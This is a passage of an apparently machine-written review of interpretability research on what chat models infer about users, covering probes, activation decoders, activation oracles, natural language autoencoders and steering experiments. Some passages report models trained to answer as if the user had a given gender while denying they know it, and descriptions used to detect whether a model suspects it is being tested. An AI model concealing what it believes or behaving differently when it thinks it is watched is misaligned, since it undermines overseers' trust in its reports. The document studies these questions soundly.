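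Five people found it uncomfortable to see the inferences, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of their details for targeted advertising. Six said the display could be unpleasant, particularly when it was wrong. One said a poorer user might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". But one participant still wanted the display, saying of a user model that was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Most participants were students and researchers with technical backgrounds, so other users may react differently.

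### When a stereotype conflicts with what the user says

A language model generated TalkTuner's conversations, so they mix user attributes, such as being a woman or a teenager, with that model's stereotypes about how such users talk. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separates the two by building the user's turns from templates. A simulated user might say "I am really into" a particular item and ask for recommendations. The researchers chose the items from 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically linked to particular groups, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. Most came from social science articles. Neutral conversations used items such as bread and water.

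The researchers built 14,000 conversations, covering 13 groups by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, and ran them with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each conversation had an introduction and six more rounds. In some introductions the user stated a group ("Hello, I'm a woman"), and in others the user only said hello or asked if they could ask some questions. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra "no information" class for users who hadn't stated a group. The probes reached 100% accuracy on the introductions, which is unsurprising when the user has just named the group, so the test was what they predicted later in the conversation.

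When users mentioned stereotypically Asian items without stating their race, the probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. On Llama, the rates were 24.6% and zero. When users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, but the inference did appear in responses to some indirect requests. For example, when asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

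Other simulated users stated one identity and then mentioned items associated with another. For Llama and OLMo, the inferred identity mostly matched the stated one, except on gender, where the probe on Llama gave the wrong one in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma's inferences followed the stereotypes more often. For users who said they were white or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe favoured the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24% to 39%. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

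Even in neutral conversations, the probes' predictions for Gemma became more random as the conversation went on, and the age probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child". The researchers therefore compared each stereotyped conversation with neutral ones. They also measured, without a trained probe, the probability the model assigned to each group's name after "I think the gender of this user is". These probabilities also shifted towards the stereotyped groups.

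Steering only partly fixed the problem. When the researchers steered the models towards the identity a user had stated, that identity became the most likely group name in more than 77% of conversations. But when the user had stated no identity and they steered towards "no information", the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Perhaps the "no information" class represented an introduction without an identity rather than a neutral view of the user.

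### How much the wording gives away

The most serious objection to TalkTuner's accuracies is that a classifier can match them without a chat model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the same conversations using only single words, pairs of words and short runs of characters, weighted by how distinctive they were.

| Attribute | Most common class | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording, whole conversation | Wording, user's turns only |
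|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

All scores are accuracies. Each reading probe scores within the 95% confidence interval of the wording score for the whole conversation, and each control probe scores below that wording score.

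A probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish a model's inference about the user from traces of the conversation's wording, which is a problem for the original claim. A model computes its activations from the conversation, so they can't contain evidence about the user that the conversation lacks, and they carry much of its wording forward. A probe that identifies older users 98% of the time may have found the model's inference about age, or it may have found traces of words like "grandchildren" and "retirement".

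Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with depth, and they took this to suggest that the probe was not just picking up the raw text. But the probe uses the activations at only one token, and it takes several layers for information from earlier words to reach that token. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if the only information reaching the token were about wording.

Another of their results suggests that the probes learned the generating models' habits. When GPT-4 judged the imaginary users' ages, it agreed with the assigned labels 88% of the time, ten points less than the age probe did. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring age groups, where a classifier trained on the labels could learn how the generating models wrote a "child" as opposed to an "adolescent". Similarly, Garg found that classifiers trained on the wording of GPT-3.5's conversations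 scored only 0.76 to 0.90 on LLaMa2Chat's, so some of the cues came from the generating model's style.

Garg proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

*U* is the share of the gap between the floor and the ceiling that the probe recovers. For gender, with the ceiling set at 1, it is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. For education, it is negative. Garg advises against relying on either number because the gap is so small that a difference of one or two points changes *U* greatly.

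Other well-known probes pass this test, so it doesn't rule out probes in general. Probes on Llama 2 that predict the coordinates of places around the world explain about 90% of the variation, compared with 61% for predictions from the spelling of the names. Probes trained to separate true from false number comparisons scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier with the same training scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

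Garg concludes that TalkTuner's accuracies can neither establish that the model represents these attributes nor rule it out. This seems right, because the instructions asked for conversations that would reveal the attribute. Even if the model represented the attribute very well, its probe could hardly predict it better than the wording alone. LLaMa2Chat could work out a user's gender, since it named the right one 86% of the time once the researchers had started its reply. It is uncertain whether the probes detect that inference and whether the model makes it unprompted. The reading probes can't be used to answer the second question, because the added sentence raises the subject of gender. The control probes avoid this problem, but they scored lower than predictions from the wording alone.

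A language model can still do better than a wording classifier by using knowledge from outside the classifier's training conversations. Suppose a user mentions planning her quinceañera, a Latin American celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday. The classifier can't use the word if it never appeared in those conversations, but a language model trained on text about the custom can infer the user's age, gender and probable background.

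Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this kind of test. Their probes learned from sentences such as "I'm an asian man" and then responded to miso soup. A classifier trained on the wording of those introductions would have had little chance to learn that connection, so it must have come largely from the model. The probe could still be registering Asian food as a topic without the model inferring that the user is Asian. Llama's story about the user's own culture suggests that the model did make an inference about the user, at least in that case.

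### From invented users to Reddit

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their gender probes transfer to real people's writing. Without further training, they applied the probes to 3,044 Reddit users from a dataset called PANDORA, giving the model five comments by each user. The labels came from the short tags that users attached to their own names. The reading probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on men and on women, was 0.85, and the control probe's was 0.70. The 2025 follow-up reports an accuracy of 89.5% on Reddit comments, also with probes trained only on synthetic conversations. The two studies use different measures, and the follow-up covers several models, so the higher number does not necessarily mean that the probes improved.

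Neither study reports a wording-only baseline for the Reddit comments, and Garg tested only the synthetic conversations. The baseline would be easy to run by training the wording classifier on the synthetic conversations and testing it on the same comments. It would probably score below 0.85, because Garg's classifier fell to 0.76 on gender when it was tested on conversations from a different generating model, and moving to Reddit comments is a bigger change. The transfer result is therefore the best reason to think that TalkTuner's probes detected more than wording, but we can't tell how much more without the baseline.

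Even if the probes clearly did better than wording alone, the control probe's weaker result would still need explaining. Chen and colleagues suggest that their synthetic data did not include the kind of request in which they embedded the comments. Another possible explanation is that the model infers gender only weakly until something raises the subject. The follow-up paper calls the analysis "delicate" because it depends on reading subtle cues among confounding variables.

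### Controls for a probe result

A text-only classifier should have the same training and test conversations as the probe, and its score should appear beside the probe's for each attribute. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that detect the operations a model performs as it reasons. It reports that the probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models. However, the phrasing of one operation, breaking a problem into parts, was so formulaic that the text alone did slightly better on one measure. In a study of users, an average across attributes could hide an attribute for which the text-only classifier does better than the probe.

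The test conversations should also differ in kind from the training ones, because a random split puts the same topics and the same generating model's habits in both sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies how models judge people's behaviour, trained its probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on an eighth, rotating through all eight. For user attributes, researchers could hold out whole topics or one of the generating models. They also need to test on natural conversations, since Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit cues failed on such conversations.

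In a review of earlier work, Garg cautions that a complex probe can learn to do the task itself, so a simple one provides better evidence. Garg also cautions that networks with random weights can support accurate probes, which makes an untrained copy of the model a useful comparison. To learn what a model has inferred while answering an ordinary request, researchers should read the activations at tokens in that exchange, without adding a sentence that asks about the user.

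The hardest test uses conversations whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes models for the capabilities a request requires, used 220 requests with misleading surface cues. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points. Because the model may be misled too, a study of user attributes would also have to record how the model treats each user and check whether the probe agrees with that treatment when both the wording and the user's true attribute suggest something else.

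## Turning a model's activations into descriptions of the user

A linear probe measures one attribute, which its designer has to choose in advance. Using probes to monitor nationality, occupation, religion and programming experience would require separate labelled conversations and a separate training run for each, and possibly for each new kind of conversation.

A decoder takes a model's activations and a question in ordinary words, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and writes an answer. It starts out as a pretrained language model, so it already has some knowledge of nationalities, jobs and religions, and it may be able to answer questions about attributes that weren't covered when it was trained as a decoder. But it can also write a convincing answer that has little to do with the activations.

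### Training a decoder to answer questions

Training a decoder requires activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody can read activations well enough to write the descriptions. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) avoids this problem by putting known information in the model's prompt. In one example, the researchers tell a model to imagine it is a pirate and then ask what colour the sky is. The model replies "It be blue, matey". They save the activations and pair them with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate".

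A decoder could learn the shortcut of looking for the word "pirate" in the activations at the instruction. So for part of the training, Pan and colleagues supplied only the activations at the question about the sky. These still contain information about the instruction, because a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The decoder is a copy of the model under study. Its input starts with a row of placeholder tokens, where the researchers insert the saved activations, and the question comes after them. Training then minimises

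*L* = −Σᵢ log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

where *h*ᵢ stands for the activations in example *i*, *q*ᵢ for the question and *r*ᵢ for the correct answer. This resembles a probe's loss, but a probe's possible answers are a short fixed list, while *r*ᵢ can be any text.

In one test, the model played a famous person or fictional character, and the decoder had to identify who it was playing from the model's activations at the user's messages. It was right 10.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which had read both sides of the conversation. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon might answer a question in much the same way, so the activations can identify the character when the text does not. However, the model's instructions named the character, so the test doesn't show how well the decoder would recover what a chat model infers about its user, most of which the model is never told.

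### Measuring revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce adapted this method to users. They could plant a fact about the user in the same way, but if the model ignored it, the decoder would learn to report a belief that the model did not act on. So they checked every planted fact against the model's behaviour.

Suppose the system prompt, a message that sets up a chat before the user writes, says that the user exercises a few times a month. The user then asks how many calories to eat per day. Choi and colleagues generated two replies to each such request and gave each reply to a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, along with the request but not the system prompt. The judge had to choose which exercise frequency the reply assumed, or "none of the above". It repeated this up to ten times per reply with the options in different orders, since the order can affect a language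 model's choice. The revealed belief is the average probability the judge gave each option.

For an example to pass, the judge had to give the planted value the highest probability, and that probability had to be more than 0.01 higher than for the same request with no system prompt. The second condition excludes replies that fit the planted value only by default. If the judge gives "USA" a probability of 0.80 both with a system prompt describing an American and with no system prompt, the reply fits an American user, but the planted fact made no difference.

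About a fifth of the examples for Llama 3.1 8B passed the filter (78,964 of 399,232), as did about a quarter for the 70B version. In many of those that failed, the attribute probably had no visible effect on the reply. The filter makes the training labels much more reliable, but the decoder then learns from cases where the inference is unusually clear. The judge also introduces errors, because it may flag a gendered assumption in a reply that a person would call neutral. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, rechecked the examples that passed and sometimes caught the judge's mistakes. They also wrote the questions and answers for training the decoder.

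### Three sets of conversations

The examples with planted facts form a dataset called SynthSys, which covers 80 attributes with 3 to 20 possible values each. Choi and colleagues trained one version of the decoder on 74 of the attributes and kept the other six for testing: gender, age group, religious affiliation, region, employment and marital status. They took activations only from the user's request, for the same reason Pan and colleagues hid the pirate instruction.

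The second dataset, SelfDescribe, has 4,000 short descriptions in which users talk about themselves. Language models wrote them based on stereotypes, such as someone who can't start the day without "a steaming bowl of kimchi jjigae". Each description ends with a request for a made-up Wikipedia infobox (the panel of basic facts beside a biography) about the user. The model's entry for country, occupation, religion or gender shows what it believes about the user. The dataset covers 62 countries, 62 occupations and 63 religions, so it's a much harder test than choosing between two or three groups. About two thirds of the descriptions passed the filter for each model.

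The third dataset, PRISM, contains real conversations and is the closest of the three to what a monitor would process in practice. One participant asked how to earn extra money to pay off credit card debt and then how to stop spending without much willpower. Such a conversation contains few clues to the writer's gender, and no deliberate ones.

### Follow-up requests can bias the result

When a conversation offers only faint evidence about the user, the follow-up request may affect the revealed belief more than the conversation does. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Relying on that request alone would suggest that the models inferred nearly every user was a woman. The skew was much weaker on SynthSys, where the system prompt states the attribute plainly enough to outweigh the default.

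The researchers found only two requests that worked acceptably on PRISM, one for a Wikipedia infobox and one for an obituary. They kept a conversation only if both requests gave the same most likely gender, whether or not it was the user's real one. This removes conversations where the two results differ, but not those where both are biased in the same way. Both requests ask for the kind of biography that well-known people get, so they might well share a bias. For the 70B model, and for every attribute except gender, the researchers found no request without heavy bias, so they used the participants' survey answers as the standard instead.

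A follow-up can also lead the model to infer something it hadn't inferred before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model asked whether a conversation was a test can combine clues it had not combined while replying. The same could happen with inferences about users. A model asked to write a user's obituary has to settle on a gender, even if gender played no part in its advice about credit cards. A revealed belief is therefore good evidence of what the model would assume if a request called for it, but weaker evidence of what it had already inferred.

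### How well the decoder reads

On PRISM, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe that Choi and colleagues had trained on the participants' actual genders, the kind of label researchers usually use.

The decoder's five-point lead over asking is modest, though, and the 73% comes from conversations in which two follow-up requests agreed. The model's belief was probably clearer in those conversations than in the ones the filter removed, so the decoder would likely do worse on everyday traffic.

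For the 70B model, the decoder's accuracy was 0.47, against 0.26 and 0.06 for the two ways of asking. The decoder bypasses the model's reluctance to name a gender, but 0.47 is about what random guessing between male and female would give. The researchers had no usable revealed belief for this model, so we can't tell whether the decoder misread the activations or correctly read a wrong guess by the model.

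The decoders did better against probes. When both were trained on SynthSys, the decoders handled new conversation formats more successfully. On the PRISM attributes other than gender, a decoder not trained on PRISM beat probes that were. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because each probe received activations from only the last five tokens before the reply, while the decoder received them from the user's whole last message. This is partly a real limitation of probes, which need a fixed-size input, but averaging activations over the whole message might have closed some of the gap.

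Asking the 8B model directly also worked well in many tests, especially with multiple-choice options and on subjects less sensitive than gender. A decoder is most useful where training has made the model evasive. The decoder may not need special data about users. When Choi and colleagues trained one on Pan and colleagues' general dataset, it was close to perfect on SelfDescribe and about as good as their own decoder on PRISM.

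### Why a good reader may fail to steer

Researchers can also use a decoder to change the activations it describes. To make the model treat a Swiss user as Lebanese, Choi and colleagues asked the decoder which country the assistant thought the user lived in. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making "Lebanon" a more probable answer. They then had the model reply from the altered activations and checked which country the reply fit.

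One decoder read only the fifteenth layer, a middle layer, and another read every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading the activations, but they differed greatly in steering. Steering with the single-layer decoder switched the decoder's own answer to the new value but changed the model's behaviour much less. With the all-layer decoder, the model's behaviour usually changed to match the new value.

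One likely reason is that a model holds the same information in many places. After an edit at layer 15, its early layers can still use the unaltered activations from the user's message when it writes a reply. But this can't fully explain the failure, because a decoder that read a different set of activations, again from every layer, was likewise accurate but failed to steer the model. The adjustments may also exploit quirks of the decoder, changing the activations so that it answers "Lebanon" even though they don't represent Lebanon to the model.

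Another experiment supports using the single-layer decoder to read the model's beliefs. The researchers used a separate method to find a few dozen neurons (individual units in the network) that affected whether the model treated a user as coming from France, India or South Korea. When they turned these neurons up, the model's behaviour changed and so did both decoders' answers, although neither decoder had been trained on such interventions. A decoder may therefore detect a change in the model's belief even if it can't be used to produce that change. Reading one layer may be enough for a dashboard that only displays inferences, but a dashboard that lets users correct them needs more than that.

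### Activation oracles

Decoders trained mainly on questions about users may answer other questions badly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained more general decoders on about a million examples in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They combined Pan and colleagues' questions with seven yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They also added a task in which the decoder receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it. This task can use any text because it needs no labels. Training a decoder for a model with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

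One of their tests used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to answer every question as if the user were of one particular gender, and to deny knowing it when asked. The oracle had to name that gender using activations from conversations that did not reveal it. It beat every earlier method that reads a model's internals, including the previous best, which used sparse autoencoders (tools that break activations down into many simpler features).

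This test avoids the main objection to TalkTuner's probes, because the conversations contained no clue to the user's gender and a classifier that used only their wording could not have found it. But training had built the belief into the model's weights, which may make it much stronger and easier to find than a guess based on a remark about a birthday party. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two versions of each question and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

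The choice of question strongly affects an oracle's answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording the questions moved scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model sees the user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question makes that answer plausible.

### Describing activations without a question

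Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need a question. They have two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a description *z* in ordinary English. A reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to work out the original activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction loss:

*L* = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

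Here *R*(*z*) is the reconstructed activation, ‖·‖² is the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, and E is the average over many activations. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor lacks the information to recover it, and the loss goes up. Training doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions, because the loss compares only activations.

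At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it hasn't been trained to read an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to describe what a language model reading a passage would be "thinking about". After this stage the autoencoder typically explains 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises that to between 60% and 80%. A penalty for moving too far from the early descriptions keeps the text readable.

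Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests to check whether the descriptions contained information that someone could infer from the conversation, including users' gender and occupation. The descriptions did contain such information, and test scores rose during training for all three Claude models studied. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test. The researchers note that a language model would probably do well on all five tests just by reading the conversation, so the results don't show that anyone needs an autoencoder to get this information.

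In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) compared how accurately Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could name a writer's age group or native language from the writer's text and from only descriptions of its own activations at a few random points in that text. They used 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups and 849 English essays by people with nine different native languages, after removing any text that revealed the answer. Across 32 phrasings of the request, the model was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions.

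This is some of the best evidence so far that a model can estimate a writer's traits without being able to report them, but the advantage may not all come from the activations. The verbaliser is a full language model, and it could make its own inferences from a fairly general activation. Qwen also had eight descriptions for each point in the text, so it could combine several guesses. The effect may also be smaller in current systems, since Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions.

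### How the language-switching fault came to light

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian is the clearest case of an autoencoder finding something a list of attributes would have missed. Nobody was looking for a belief about the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found "Russian" even in descriptions of activations from before the user mentioned vodka. They argue that it is hard to imagine a question that would have led an oracle to the same finding.

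They also counted how often the descriptions named each language in the five conversations that ended in a language switch. The descriptions hardly ever named a foreign language other than the one used in the eventual reply, which makes it unlikely that the verbaliser just tends to mention foreign languages.

The frequent mentions of Russian could mean that the model had inferred something about the user, or that it was already preparing to reply in Russian. The descriptions refer to the user's native language, which favours the first explanation. The faulty training data is consistent with both, because its prompts were translated and its replies were not. A model trained on it could learn either to infer where the writer came from or to predict the language of the reply.

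### Fluent descriptions that are false

Most of the specific claims in these descriptions are wrong. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the autoencoder named a source that the passage never mentioned, an error researchers call confabulation.

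*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model read only the description an autoencoder produced and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or whether it named anyone. A second judge read both the description and the text, and checked each claim in the description.

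| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Both columns can be high because a description may get the general idea right and invent the details. One text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The description was right that the text gave someone's real name, but the three names it offered were all wrong. A description of a user could be wrong in the same way. If it mentions a nurse from Ohio with two sons, the model may have inferred only that the user works in health care, and the verbaliser may have made up the rest.

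The training does little to prevent this, because it rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by training an autoencoder on Qwen2.5 7B as usual, except that Claude wrote false summaries for the first stage. Although 99.3% of its claims were false, the autoencoder explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for one that started from honest summaries. Even with honest summaries, the share of claims that were accurate fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

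False text can lead back to the right activation partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and much of the reconstruction depends on that word. False details may also vary with the subject in a regular way, so the reconstructor learns to use them as a code. A description can therefore identify an activation almost perfectly and still describe its contents poorly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related result by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

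It's unclear whether longer training leads to more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, false claims and badly written text increased as reconstruction improved. Changing the reward to account for the whole range of activations a description might fit limited the increase, but many false claims remained.

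### Which checks catch a false description

Comparing a description with the conversation catches invented quotations, names and events, and takes few resources. It works badly for beliefs about the user, because those are often absent from the text. A judge that checked the descriptions of the language-switching conversations against the English messages might well have marked "native Russian speaker" as unsupported. That would have been correct about the text, but it would have discarded the most important finding. Lek and colleagues make clear that their second judge measures whether the source text supports a description, not whether the description is accurate about the model's internal computation.

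Bazzani and Mossing used the same comparison in a short final phase of training, rewarding claims that a judge could confirm and penalising those it could refute. The descriptions became more accurate, with no meaningful loss on the tests of age and native language. An earlier attempt to do this throughout training had mostly made the descriptions vaguer. Their judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including any about the model's inner state, so the method doesn't directly reward accuracy about what the model believes.

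Repetition across tokens is more useful for a belief about the user, which should last for more than one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and that broad themes were more reliable than details. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to be used to judge a single claim. All these results concern claims about the text, which the researchers could check, and may not carry over to claims about what a model believes.

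A better test is to change the conversation and see whether the description changes as it should. Replacing vodka with champagne was a small test of this kind, although it examined the reply rather than the description. The study of whether Claude suspects it is being tested did examine the descriptions, for example after rewriting artificial prompts to seem more natural. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique, accepts that some state in the model differs between tests and real use. But that state might be something simpler than suspicion, such as a response to the typical style of test questions. A researcher studying users could swap one clue for another of equal strength, such as a different dish from the same country, and check that the inferred nationality stays the same.

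Another approach is to restrict what the decoder can use. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that compresses the activations into a small number of active concepts, and the decoder has to work from those alone. A researcher can then look up which concepts were active when the decoder gave its answer. If the decoder described a user as a beginner but none of the active concepts related to skill, the researcher would have little reason to trust the answer.

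These checks take a lot of computation, which limits how often anyone can run them. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reading only a sample of tokens can miss a belief that shows up briefly. In one safety test, the descriptions of 50 sampled tokens indicated that the model suspected a test less often than the model openly wrote that it did. Anthropic's researchers use the descriptions mainly to suggest explanations, which they then try to confirm in other ways.

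Even an accurate description of a model's belief about the user may not show whether that belief affects the reply. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several tools for reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the conversation alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

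## Changing the inferred user to see whether the answer changes

A model can hold information about a person without using it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score and loan, but one had a typically white American name and the other a typically Black American name. Gemma approved 27.27% of the first group and 27.13% of the second. Its activations still differed between the groups, and the difference grew through the layers until just before the last one.

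A probe might well have identified the applicant's race from those activations, although race made almost no difference to the decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that an accurate probe shows that information is present but doesn't show that the model depends on it. A chat model could infer that a user is elderly and still give the same answer it would give anyone else. A dashboard showing the user's age would then be accurate but wouldn't explain the answer.

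### Adding and removing a direction

Steering tests whether an inference matters by changing the activations while leaving the conversation alone. To steer a model towards treating its user as an expert, researchers can average its activations over conversations with experts and subtract the average for beginners. The difference is a direction *v*, which they add to the activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

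The number α sets the strength. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that, in three small open models, adding an "expertise" direction raised the reading level of the answers and subtracting it lowered the level.

However, a successful steering test doesn't prove that the model normally uses the information. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 applications with white names that Gemma had approved and added the average difference in activations between Black and white names. In some middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals, but only when they scaled the difference by up to 40 times. The opposite change rarely turned refusals of applicants with Black names into approvals. The difference can therefore change a decision when amplified, but the equal approval rates show that it ordinarily doesn't.

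Removing a direction is a more direct test of what the model relies on:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v̂* · *h*) *v̂*

Here *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1, so the formula deletes the part of the activation along *v*. If the answer changes, the model was probably using something in that part. If it doesn't, the model may not use the attribute, or may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Controls for a steering test

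The direction a probe reads may differ from the one the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B, which had instructions to give false answers about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

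Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements not used to choose the features (12.2% against 8.5%), so the probe-only features had some effect on the answers. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output nearly five times as much as removing the shared ones. If a steering test is checked with the same probe that supplied the direction, the probe's readout could therefore change a lot while the model's behaviour changes very little.

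Any sufficiently large change to the activations will disturb a model, so researchers also need to try random changes of equal size. Even this is a fairly weak control, because a random direction seldom corresponds to anything the model represents. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and scored 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Random directions moved the scores by about 0.007 points, while directions for real behaviours significantly affected 33% to 50% of the other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points.

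Steering with an unrelated attribute is therefore a better check that an effect is specific. If steering towards "expert" makes the answers harder to read, steering towards "European" should not do the same. This check matters for the expertise result in particular, because Ong and colleagues found that one pattern, answers becoming fuller or terser, accounted for about 64% of the variation in steering's effects. Even so, roughly half of the significant side effects stayed much the same after they removed that pattern.

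Researchers also have to check whether the change did what they intended. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call a change complete if it fully transforms the model's representation of the target, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both with separately trained probes and combine them as

*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

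where *C* is completeness and *S* is selectivity. A change with *C* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.5 scores 0.64. In tests on BERT, a small and much older language model, no method was reliable in every layer, and methods that erased a property did far worse than methods that replaced one value with another. A failed removal is thus weak evidence that the model ignores an attribute.

### Belief Self-Distillation

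Ordinary steering uses a direction that separates two groups of conversations, without ensuring that the model responds to it. Holmov and colleagues introduced Belief Self-Distillation in September 2026, which learns both where to make the change and what to change.

The method uses two copies of the same model and leaves the weights of both unchanged. One copy, the teacher, reads a conversation. The other, the student, receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. A "read map" *A* compresses the teacher's activation at the last token, *h*ₜ, into a vector of 128 numbers, a thirty-second of its original size. A "write map" *B* expands that vector and adds it to the student's activation, *h*ₛ:

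*v* = *A h*ₜ  and  *h*ₛ′ = *h*ₛ + *B v*

Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, to minimise

*L* = E[ *D*ₖₗ( *b* ‖ *b̂* ) ]

where *b* is the set of probabilities the model gives to the options after reading the conversation, and *b̂* is the set the student gives. The divergence *D*ₖₗ is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. E is the average over conversations and attributes. Since the student never sees the conversation, anything it learns about this particular user has to come through the 128 numbers.

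The researchers chose 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The others are trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, interaction style, intent, complexity of reasoning, truth-seeking, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence. About 27,000 of the 58,000 conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chats. The rest were adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, which supplied attitudes and intentions that are rare in ordinary chats.

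To steer a model from "male" to "female", for example, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average vector for users the model took to be men from the average for those it took to be women. They added the result through *B* and asked the model about the user's gender again. They did this for 86 pairs of values, with 50 examples each, and counted how often the answer changed.

| Model | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
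|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Each method used the most effective strength that still let the model give a usable answer at least 85% of the time. The random control is necessary because even a meaningless change altered more than a quarter of the answers on Qwen. Replacing the learned write map *B* with a random map made steering less effective for 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama, 71 on OLMo and 62 on Qwen.

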